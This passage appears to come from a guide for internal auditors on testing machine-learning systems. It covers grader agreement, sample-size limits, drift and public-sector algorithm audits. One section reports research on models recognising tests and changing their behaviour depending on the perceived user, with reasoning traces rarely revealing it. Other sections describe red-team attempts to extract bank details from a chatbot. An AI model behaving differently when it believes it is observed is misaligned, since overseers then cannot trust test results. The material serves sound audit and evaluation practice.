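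This check can fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes failures in benchmark audits, with examples from its researchers' own software. In one, a program changed the labels on multiple-choice questions to see whether the model's answers would change. The scoring program built its questions separately and did not use the new labels, so the model would receive the original questions every time and look perfectly stable. An auditor can guard against this without reading code by asking for ten of the exact inputs the model received and reading them.

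### Grading the answers

Somebody has to read the chatbot's answers to grade them. Reading thousands takes weeks, so testers often use another language model as the grader.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared such a grader with human raters on answers to legal questions. Both accepted 61.2 percent of the answers and both rejected 27.1 percent, so they agreed on 88.3 percent. The grader rejected another 10.8 percent that the raters accepted, and accepted 0.9 percent that the raters rejected. The system therefore got 62.1 percent of its answers right by the grader's count and 72.0 percent by the raters' count, a gap of about ten points despite the 88 percent agreement.

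Agreement also looks better than it is because graders often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the legal example, chance alone would produce agreement on 55.3 percent of the answers, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare. If 95 percent of the chatbot's answers are fine, a grader that approves every answer agrees with people 95 percent of the time but has a kappa of zero.

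Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 automated graders across about 541,000 judgments. On one widely used benchmark, 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Two graders gave almost the same verdicts on repeat runs but clearly favoured answers in a particular position. An auditor would naturally test a grader by running it twice, and these two would have passed. Swapping the order of the answers exposes the bias, and a generalist can do that too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the swap changed 32 percent of the smallest grader's verdicts and 12 to 15 percent of those of some stronger graders.

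Fixed scoring rules can also misgrade answers. In one physics benchmark that Ansari and colleagues examined, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The answer key had the equivalent (√6/18)P, and the scoring program marked the model's answer wrong. On three benchmarks with questions from public sources, the experts blamed the grader or the question for 148 of the 152 failures they reviewed. They reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they had little chance of finding wrong answers marked right. The chatbot's auditors should look mainly for wrong answers marked right, because a grader that misses a disclosure makes the chatbot look safer than it is. They can regrade 50 of the passes by hand.

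Correcting a score for the grader's known errors is a specialist's job, and specialists can get it wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that if testers use the same correction for two models, the worse model can come out ahead with apparently high confidence. The human grades used to make the correction also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these affect the final score.

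### What sixty passes prove

Suppose the contractor makes 60 attempts to get bank details out of the chatbot, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 refusals is (1 − p)^60. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 percent

So although no attempt succeeded in the test, the chatbot's true failure rate could still be nearly one in twenty. If fraudsters made 1,000 similar attempts in a year, up to 49 successes would be consistent with the test result.

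The limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To bring it down to 0.1 percent, the contractor needs about 2,995 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 in all if one fails. She may be able to afford that many short questions, but longer tasks cost far more. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost $40,000 to run once.

Many testers would report the 60 refusals as a failure rate of 0 percent, plus or minus 0. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero whenever every test passes, and an auditor can at least refuse to accept that as the error margin. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the formula for small evaluations. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of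 the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code.

The 4.9 percent also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the contractor invented six stories, such as the new accountant and the lost paperwork, and wrote each in ten wordings. If the chatbot refuses one version of a story, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group:

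design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 60 attempts are equivalent to 60/5.5, or about 11, independent ones, and the limit rises from 4.9 to roughly 24 percent. The contractor needs more stories rather than more wordings, because even a thousand versions of each existing story would give her the equivalent of only 12 independent attempts.

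The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. When every attempt passes, the results contain no information about how strongly failures would cluster, so the contractor has to use similar tests to justify a figure. The limit ranges from 4.9 percent with no correlation to 39 percent with perfect correlation. A generalist who cannot judge the contractor's argument can still count the stories and ask for both of these limits.

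The same formula applies to panels of automated graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders, so together they gave about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. Three frontier models from different companies were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors overlapped so much that they were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. If the contractor reports that three leading models all approved the chatbot's answers, she has little more evidence than one model's approval would give her.

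### Why auditors' usual sample sizes do not transfer

To most auditors, 60 looks like a generous sample, because they commonly test between 25 and 60 items for a control that staff carry out many times a day. The arithmetic is the same as the contractor's. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from the American accountants' guide to sampling, gives an upper limit on the deviation rate of 2.0 percent for 150 items without a deviation and 1.0 percent for 300.

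A limit of about 5 percent is often good enough for a control because a deviation rarely causes a loss. If a payment lacks its second approval, the payment is probably still correct, and another control may catch it if it isn't. But when the chatbot discloses bank details, the harm has already happened.

The populations are different too. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, requires auditors to select a sample so that every item in the population has a chance of selection. An auditor can do this with 2026's payments, because the ledger lists them all, but not with the tricks fraudsters will try next year, because nobody has a list of those. The contractor's limit therefore applies only to attempts like her own, and no formula can extend it to other kinds.

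Sampling theory doesn't cover mistakes in grading either. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the evaluation of a sample concerns only how likely the sample is to include deviations in proportion to their frequency in the population, not how the auditor treats them. This hardly matters for a missing signature, which anyone can spot. But if the chatbot's grader notices only 60 percent of disclosures, the limit of 4.9 percent becomes 8.1 percent.

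One audit rule does transfer to machine learning testing and is worth adopting. If auditors cannot test an item they selected, the AUASB tells them to count it as a deviation. A tester whose system times out on four of 60 cases might drop them and report 56 passes, with an upper limit of 5.2 percent on the failure rate. Counting them as failures raises that limit to about 15 percent.

### How a good average can hide a bad result

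The contractor also tests the invoice model on 10,000 invoices, and she already knows which are good and which are duplicates. Her confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's decisions with the correct answers, has separate rows for large and small suppliers.

| Invoice | Model holds it | Model releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Large supplier, duplicate | 88 | 2 |
| Large supplier, good | 89 | 8,821 |
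| Small supplier, duplicate | 4 | 6 |
| Small supplier, good | 99 | 891 |

Overall, the model is right 98 percent of the time. It catches 92 of the 100 duplicates and wrongly holds 188 of the 9,900 good invoices, or 1.9 percent, so it meets both of the company's targets. For small suppliers, it catches four duplicates out of ten and holds 10 percent of the good invoices, while for large suppliers it holds 1 percent. A small supplier is therefore ten times as likely as a large one to wait for money that the company owes it. The overall figures don't show this difference because large suppliers send nine tenths of the invoices.

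Ten duplicates is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval for the catch rate among small suppliers (17 to 69 percent) is well below the 90 percent target.

Anyone who can use a pivot table can produce this breakdown. The hard part is thinking of the right groups, and knowing accounts payable helps more with that than knowing statistics. An experienced purchasing auditor might suggest new suppliers, foreign currencies and scanned paper invoices. The contractor should write down the list before she looks at the results, because if she tries 20 groups, one will probably look bad by chance.

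### When the result goes out of date

A test covers one version of a system on one set of cases, so the auditor first checks whether that version is the one now in use. For the invoice model, this should be recorded in the release log, but the chatbot's vendor may have changed the model without renaming the product.

Drift is harder to notice because the invoices change while the model stays the same. The manufacturer could watch for it by counting missed duplicates, much as bank validators compare predictions with outcomes. It receives about 50 duplicates a quarter, and at a catch rate of 90 percent the model misses five of them on average. If the contractor set an alarm at ten misses, chance alone would set it off in about one quarter in 40, which is tolerable. But if the catch rate fell to 80 percent, the alarm would still not go off in 44 percent of quarters. The company also doesn't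 find out about every duplicate it pays, though these figures assume it does.

A generalist can look for changes that might cause errors instead of waiting for the errors to appear. If a tenth of last month's invoices came from a country that does not appear in the test file, the old test result is little evidence of how the system handles those invoices, whatever the alarm shows. For the chatbot, the company can repeat the 60 attempts every month. It should hold some of them in reserve, because a vendor that trains on customers' conversations may train on the test.

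### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, much as warehouse staff may tidy up before an announced audit. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like in 76 to 89 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. Neither result shows that a model acts on the difference.

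The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers adjusted models' internal signals of being under test. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. In another experiment, researchers added remarks about testing to open models' written reasoning or removed them, and the answers changed very little. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

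A related study from August 2026, *User awareness in frontier models*, is more directly useful to auditors. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, investigated whether models behave differently depending on who they think the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues compiled four groups of 70 user identities: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put each identity into the email address and memory file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passes to the model. Claude then did four tasks of about 100 items each, with the same items for every identity. It predicted its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, and responded to possibly harmful requests.

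The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures rather than ordinary users, Claude's confidence in its predictions about itself fell by 1.4 percentage points and its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points. Its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale, and the rate of outright refusals barely changed. The effects were much larger for particular people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, the share of trials in which Claude reasoned before answering rose by 25 points, and Claude treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Invented employees of AI organisations shifted the results in the same direction as their famous colleagues, but by less.

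In a narrower comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Monitoring the models' reasoning would not have revealed much, because in the main experiment Claude mentioned who the user was in its reasoning in only 0.84 percent of trials, and the possibility of a test in 1.5 percent.

Zhong and colleagues expanded the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped some that had not, including one in which the model judged whether other AI systems had cheated. The dropped tasks tended to have more objective answers, so the effect may be weak or absent on questions such as whether an invoice is a duplicate. None of the identities in the study was an internal auditor. It is still sensible for the contractor to test the chatbot from an ordinary supplier's account, without her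 name or her firm's in the context, and a generalist can check the logs to confirm that she did.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model in real use, "when it doesn't think that you're looking", as he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that such sampling cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right. The manufacturer's auditors can read 200 real conversations from the chatbot's log and learn how it treats ordinary suppliers, but they will probably not learn how it treats a fraudster, because the sample may not include one.

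### What specialists cannot fix either

Expert review does not guarantee sound tests. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second review of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about one in six of the published problems was faulty. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

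More expertise would have helped there, as it helps with grouped test cases, biased graders and badly chosen metrics. Other faults would remain even if the manufacturer hired a specialist. Sixty attempts are too few to prove a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and nobody can draw a random sample of frauds that have not been invented yet. If the vendor will not disclose its training data, the contractor can look for signs of contamination but cannot rule it out, however skilled she is. Models that adapt to the person using them are a problem for specialists too. Steinhardt told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

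An audit committee should therefore find out what is preventing an adequate test before it pays for a second expert. If the auditors lack the skill, hiring someone is justified. If they lack access, the company should negotiate with the vendor, preferably before it signs the contract. If the failure is too rare to measure or the model may detect that it is being tested, it is often better to change the system so that less depends on the model's behaviour. The manufacturer, for example, could remove bank details from the records that the chatbot can read. A generalist can test that restriction in an afternoon, and it works whether or not the chatbot detects the test.

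## What government auditors found when they examined algorithms

Companies rarely publish internal audit reports, so outsiders seldom learn what the auditors found about a machine learning system. National audit offices, which examine how governments spend money and run programmes, publish their findings and methods. Unlike internal auditors, their staff work outside the bodies they audit, but many have the same training in governance and controls. Their reports are therefore the best public evidence of what auditors with that training can find.

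### Nine Dutch algorithms

In May 2022 the Dutch national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), reported on nine algorithms the government was using. The full report is *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), and the English summary is *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The Court counts any set of rules that a computer follows automatically as an algorithm, so the term covers much more than machine learning.

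The auditors started from a list they had compiled for an earlier audit and added cases from the press, the national ombudsman and other sources. They chose algorithms that strongly affect people or businesses and that they thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. They also wanted a spread of policy areas and technical types. They considered only algorithms in current use, which excluded a notorious model that the benefits office had used until July 2020 to pick out applications for manual checks. The data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

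| What the algorithm does | Type | Met the requirements? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Data exchange | Yes | |
| Flags welfare payments for councils to check | Data exchange | Yes | |
| Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Yes | |
| Helps assess housing benefit claims | Decision tree | No | IT controls |
| Helps assess state pension claims | Decision tree | No | IT controls |
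| Rates applications for pandemic business support | Risk model | No | IT controls |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | No | Outsourcing, IT controls |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | No | Outsourcing, privacy, bias checks, IT controls |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Learning algorithm | No | Privacy, bias checks, IT controls |

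The Court classed only the last two as technically complex, and neither passed. The auditors looked for risky algorithms, so six failures out of nine does not show how often Dutch government algorithms fail. The Court warned against drawing general conclusions.

### How the auditors reached a verdict

The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit had to write its own criteria, which it published in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). They contain 63 questions: eight on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy and 16 on IT management. A fifth heading, ethics, has no questions of its own, because the Court linked ethical principles to the questions under the other four.

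Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues report in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that the questions on models and data were the hardest to write. Even the word "algorithm" meant different things to lawyers, IT staff and data scientists, so the Court held sessions with outside experts to agree on terms. When several agencies later disputed the 2022 findings, the Court could reply that it had taken its criteria from existing laws and standards.

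For every risk, the Court asked the agency to explain how it limited that risk and to supply documents as proof. At least two auditors judged whether each control was effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if even one important element was at high risk. The agencies could comment on the ratings before the whole team settled them, and this corrected at least one mistake. The auditors had written in the draft that the passport photo agency had no public privacy policy, and the agency showed that it had one.

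The auditors worked from documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. They also saw the models and could usually explain in outline how these worked. They did not report running any algorithm on test cases or analysing its results.

The Court's report does not state the team's professions. Of the four staff who wrote about building the criteria, two have doctorates and a third lists qualifications in accountancy and IT auditing, so the Court evidently had more than generalists on staff.

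### Faults in controls and faults in results

All six algorithms that failed had weak IT controls, and all three that passed had good ones. The six agencies could not tell whether anyone besides the staff who needed to could access the algorithm and its data, or change the algorithm. An IT auditor who looked only at access, changes and back-ups would have found fault with the same six. The Court had been reporting similar problems in government IT for years.

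The passport photo system was one of the failures. Without analysing any photos, the auditors found that the agency had outsourced the system's development and maintenance under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. Agency staff did not know which features of a photo the software considered and could not check whether it still worked properly. They also had no way of noticing if it rejected photos of people from some groups more often.

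The other faults listed in the report are also missing controls, which auditors can find with ordinary audit evidence. Measuring the consequences would have required data from the systems themselves.

| Fault | Evidence that is enough to find it | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who can change the algorithm | User lists and change records | Whether anyone has changed it improperly |
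| The supplier has no agreed targets | The contract | How many good photos the software rejects |
| Nobody compares the cases going in with those coming out | Processing records | How many people's cases have disappeared |
| Nobody checks for bias | Interviews and test records | Whether some groups get worse results |
| Nobody compares support decisions with the applications | Evaluation records | How many businesses got the wrong decision |

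The crime prediction system shows how large the gap can be. It learned from historical police data. If officers had checked some districts more intensively in the past, they would have recorded more crime there, and the system would probably send them back. The Court described this risk and found that the police did not check for it, but it could conclude only that it could not rule out bias. To go further, an auditor would need a measure of crime that did not depend on where the police had looked, such as a victim survey, and even a specialist would find that difficult.

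A pass is also not necessarily evidence that an algorithm makes few errors. The traffic fine algorithm met the requirements partly because the collection agency had agreed service levels with the vehicle register and monitored performance and disruptions. The Court did not report how many fines went to the wrong person.

Government inspectors, who are separate from the Court, have since found faults in the results of another Dutch system. The probation service used tools to estimate the risk that an offender would reoffend. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the inspectors found one system relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. It underestimated the risk in most cases, particularly for drug users and people with serious psychological problems. The service stopped using the tools. Any generalist can ask where a model's data came from and see that old data about Swedish prisoners is a serious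 concern. Showing that the estimates are too low, and for whom, requires someone who can check the calculation or compare the estimates with how many people reoffend.

### What followed the Dutch audit

The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while agencies fixed the faults, and their answers satisfied her for the time being. Asking them was quick, but it meant relying on officials inside the government whose controls had just failed. The Netherlands Court of Audit was less satisfied, and in its press release *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

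An audit in October 2024 was much broader than the one in 2022. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the Court counted 433 AI systems, of which about half had no proper risk assessment and only 5 percent were in the public register of algorithms. The systems belonged to 70 departments and agencies. Most were classed as "minimal risk", but that label is somewhat doubtful if half of the systems were never properly assessed. Counting systems in this way also cannot show whether any of them works well.

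### The audit offices' own guides

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have written a joint guide to auditing machine learning. They drew on audits of ordinary software, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof. The guide has a catalogue of audit topics and tests, and a spreadsheet for working through them. It is for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not machine learning experts, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*.

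Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian office that helped to write the guide, says in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditors do "not necessarily" need highly specialised knowledge. Much of the work resembles the audit of any project: an auditor asks whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. But he says this depends on good documentation and on the agency having staff who understand the model, conditions the Dutch passport photo agency would have struggled to meet.

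Britain's National Audit Office expects more of auditors. Its *How to audit artificial intelligence models* says they should understand the main principles of machine learning, common programming languages and how developers implement models. They should also be able to use suitable software tools and have a basic grasp of cloud services. Few generalists can read code, so these requirements in effect describe a specialist, or a team that includes one.

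The two positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. Asking about goals and maintenance takes no programming. Two of the checks that Beckstrom describes do:

- Reproduce the model. If the developers documented their code, hardware and software properly, an auditor with enough machine learning knowledge can test whether their work is reproducible.
- Compare it with other models. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice model catches 91 percent of duplicates, and a simple decision tree trained on the same invoices catches 90 percent. The company would then need a good reason for using the one that nobody can explain.

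The National Audit Office also warns that developers tend to concentrate on improving a numerical score and may neglect fairness or legal compliance. The manager who owns the model is nearly always someone else, and may never have told the developers what else the model had to do. An auditor could check for this by asking the manager and the developers separately for the model's three most important requirements, and reporting any differences as a finding.

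The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its own framework in June 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofits, and groups good practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Ariga (2023), then the GAO's chief data scientist, told the Senate that each practice includes questions for agencies and auditors, and procedures for auditors and outside assessors.

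According to *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, in the journal of INTOSAI, the international association of audit offices, the framework "enables non-experts to ask the right questions". That is probably true, and useful, but somebody still has to judge the answers. Neither the GAO nor the Norwegian audit office has relied on questions alone, since both have employed chief data scientists.

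### Checking the checkers in New York

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. Any auditor can check this calculation. However, *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. A tool could reject every applicant over 50, or fail to identify good employees, and still have ratios close to 1.

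The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One company may account for several of the 17.

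The Comptroller blamed the department's procedures. The department's reviewers had a formal Enforcement Workbook for such cases and could consult the city's technology office, but they did not use either, so the comparison cannot show which would have helped more. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. A generalist with a checklist could find a missing web page or an auditor with a conflict of interest. Finding faults in data and methods is more likely to require the technology office. The city could cheaply test which helps more by having new reviewers go through the 32 cases with the workbook alone, and then again with technical help.

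Nobody knows how many of the 17 potential violations are real. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office in future, but would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations.

The 32 companies are also an unusual group because they came from lists of employers that had published a bias audit, so the comparison excludes any that ignored the law. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024 and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the others may not be required to publish one, because the law applies only if an employer gives a tool's output more weight than any other criterion, relies on it alone or uses it to overrule people.

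The Comptroller's clearest evidence came from test calls to the city's 311 hotline. State auditors called to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. This is a serious flaw in the design of the department's enforcement, because it had relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The auditors needed no knowledge of hiring tools to find it.

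None of this work tested a hiring tool directly. The employers' auditors calculated ratios, the department read the published results, and the Comptroller checked the department's reading of them. If an employer's auditor had used bad data, the Comptroller would have been the least likely to notice, being furthest from the tool.

Another state audit, in August 2026, looked at how the city governs its own AI. It found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase may well reflect better reporting, but the list could still be incomplete. A generalist could check for missing tools by comparing the list with a few agencies' software contracts.

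### What the cases show about mixed teams

In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit tried its questions on three algorithms, including a face recognition system. It then recommended that teams auditing algorithms include people from several disciplines, because different people use a collection of algorithms at different stages of a process, and no single auditor is likely to understand all of it.

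One of the Court's 63 questions, on target leakage, shows why this is good advice. Target leakage occurs when a model learns from information that becomes available only after the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose the manufacturer's developers had trained the invoice model on a field recording refunds from suppliers. The model would detect old duplicates very well, because suppliers refund duplicate payments, but the field is always empty when a new invoice arrives. A data scientist working alone could miss this fault by not knowing when staff fill in the refund field, and an accounts payable auditor could miss it by not knowing that leakage is a danger.

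The case for mixed teams still rests mostly on argument, because none of these audits compared a mixed team with a team of generalists on the same system. The New York case comes closest, but its reviewers ignored both their own checklist and the experts available to them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

The Dutch audit also shows that an audit office can have technical staff and still gather little technical evidence. The Court had people who could write 24 questions about models and data, but it judged all nine algorithms largely on documents and interviews. That was defensible for an office covering nine systems in one audit. But an audit committee that pays for a data scientist should include a test of the model in the audit plan, because otherwise the data scientist may spend the engagement reading policies.

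### How far the findings extend to general-purpose models

Seven of the nine Dutch algorithms were simple tools such as decision trees and data exchanges. The two complex ones supported officials and made no decisions automatically. The auditors could usually see how a model worked, at least in outline. An agency that rents a frontier model from a vendor is in the same position as the passport photo agency, but its supplier is harder to bargain with.

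The Court's auditors asked whether developers had justified their training settings, kept training and test data apart, and used data that represented the intended use. An agency that rents a frontier model could seldom answer questions like these, so an auditor would write "black box" in every report, which would be accurate but would not help anyone distinguish a good use of the model from a bad one. The questions about access, contracts, monitoring and responsibility still work because they concern the agency rather than the model.

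New York's ratios have a different limitation. They can be calculated only when a tool selects or scores applicants. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to compare five CVs and then decides for herself, there may be no selection to count, and the law may not cover her employer.

An auditor could still test the chatbot by submitting 200 CVs twice, changing only the names, and counting how often its advice changes. She would also have to submit some CVs twice unchanged, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. A statistician should check the numbers, but the auditor doesn't need access to the vendor's model or training data.

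## How auditors rely on specialists and automated tools

When a statistician checks the numbers from an auditor's test, the auditor has to decide whether to sign off on the result. The manufacturer's team faces the same decision about the contractor who tried 60 times to get bank details out of the chatbot. Nobody on the team could have designed those attempts, so using her report means relying on her work. For such decisions, external auditors follow ISA 620, the international standard on using an expert's work in a financial audit, and internal auditors follow the IIA's Standard 9.5, on coordination and reliance.

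| Step | ISA 620 | Standard 9.5 | With the chatbot contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Required | Advice: understand the objectives and scope | Does the 1 October version give bank details to people with no right to them? |
| Check competence and objectivity | Required, including questions about an outside expert's interests | Advice: look at experience, reporting lines and conflicts of interest | Faults she has found in similar systems; any work for the chatbot's vendor |
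| Agree the method | Required | Advice, for long-term reliance | The definition of a disclosure and the number of different stories |
| Test inputs and assumptions | Required where they are significant | Advice: consider the method and the care taken | Logs, version, type of account, assumed correlation |
| Judge whether the result supports the conclusion | Required | Advice: ask whether the findings are reasonable and the evidence sufficient | Sixty refusals do not support "the chatbot never discloses bank details" |
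| Keep responsibility | Required | Required | The chief audit executive answers for the conclusion |

The UK audit regulator's version, FRC's *ISA (UK) 620* (2019), takes auditors through much the same sequence.

Most of the IIA's guidance on relying on other assurance providers is advice. The IIA does require a chief audit executive to coordinate with these providers and consider relying on their work. If she relies on it, she must document her reasons, and she remains responsible for the conclusions. The IIA suggests, but does not require, that she consider the providers' competence, conflicts of interest and evidence. If the work turns out to be inadequate, her team can retest or redo it.

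The IIA also suggests an assurance map, a grid that lists who checks each risk. The IIA's *Global Practice Guide* (2025) includes recording how much assurance each provider gives over each area. At the manufacturer, the map might show that three groups review the governance of the invoice model but nobody measures its catch rate. Drawing the map takes no technical skill, and the chief audit executive can use it to decide where to spend money on specialists.

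External auditors' rules on using outside experts have recently become stricter. In 2025 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants issued a standard that requires accountants who use an outside expert's work to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity (IAASB, 2026). The IAASB then amended ISA 620 to match that standard. According to the IAASB, how closely an auditor checks an expert now depends partly on whether the auditor's ethical rules cover experts. It also depends on the risk of a serious misstatement, how much the audit needs the expert's work, and the auditor's past experience with that expert.

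Internal auditors could sensibly borrow the last three. The contractor's report provides nearly all the evidence about bank details, nobody at the manufacturer has worked with her before, and a disclosure would do real harm, so she needs closer checking than a consultant who confirms the settings on a server.

### Judging work that the auditor could not do

*International Standard on Auditing 620*, reprinted by Masomo Msingi, requires the auditor to understand the expert's field well enough to set the scope of the work and evaluate whether it is adequate. This is awkward because she hired the expert for knowledge she lacked. For example, an auditor who reads about 60 refusals will probably ask which version the contractor tested, but she will not ask how many different stories the contractor used unless she already knows why it matters.

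Staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, have also warned that a specialist's work "often is not entirely transparent to the auditor", who may lack both full access to it and the specialist's skill, CFO Dive reported.

*Does Status Equal Substance?* (Gold, Kadous and Leiby, 2024) reports an experiment in which auditors mistook a specialist's social status for competence unless something prompted them to separate the two. Status had one benefit, which was that auditors relied more on a prestigious specialist when she disagreed with the client, because they saw her as a powerful ally. A chief audit executive can provide the prompt with a form that has separate questions about how well known the specialist is and what faults she has found in similar systems.

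Auditors can also test the specialist. The IT department could make a copy of the chatbot with invented supplier records and a deliberate weakness, such as an instruction to give bank details to anyone who quotes a valid invoice number. The specialist's contract would warn her that one of the versions she tests might be faulty. If she misses the weakness, 60 refusals from the real chatbot are poor evidence that it is secure. Finding it would show that she can detect at least one kind of fault. For broader assurance, the auditors could pay another specialist for two days to criticise the test plan before the work starts, while it is still easy to change.

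### How financial auditors treat valuation specialists

Financial auditors have long relied on valuation specialists, who estimate what an asset is worth when it has no market price. For *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, Griffith (2014) interviewed 28 auditors who had worked extensively with these specialists. The specialists did most of the hardest work, such as evaluating the client's method, while the auditors drew the overall conclusion. One partner described reviewing a specialist's work as "reading through and making sure that it makes sense". Ten of the 28 described cases in which the team relied on the work without extensive review.

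Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees told Griffith that the audit team edits and finalises the specialist's memo. Many of the edits only clarify the wording, but teams also delete passages that conflict with the rest of the file. One manager would not want the specialist to comment on the client's prospects "if it contradicted what we've documented that we expect". Auditors also decide which client documents the specialist sees. Griffith found that auditors tend to make specialists' work fit the view the audit team already holds.

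In *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, Griffith (2019) added interviews with 14 specialists to interviews with apparently the same 28 auditors. She concluded that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight".

Other researchers have found the opposite fault, that auditors rely too much on specialists. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* and found this among their problems. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, note that studies have found both over-reliance and neglect. A team can do both if it accepts a specialist's number without checking it and ignores the warning that came with it.

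### What happens to a caveat

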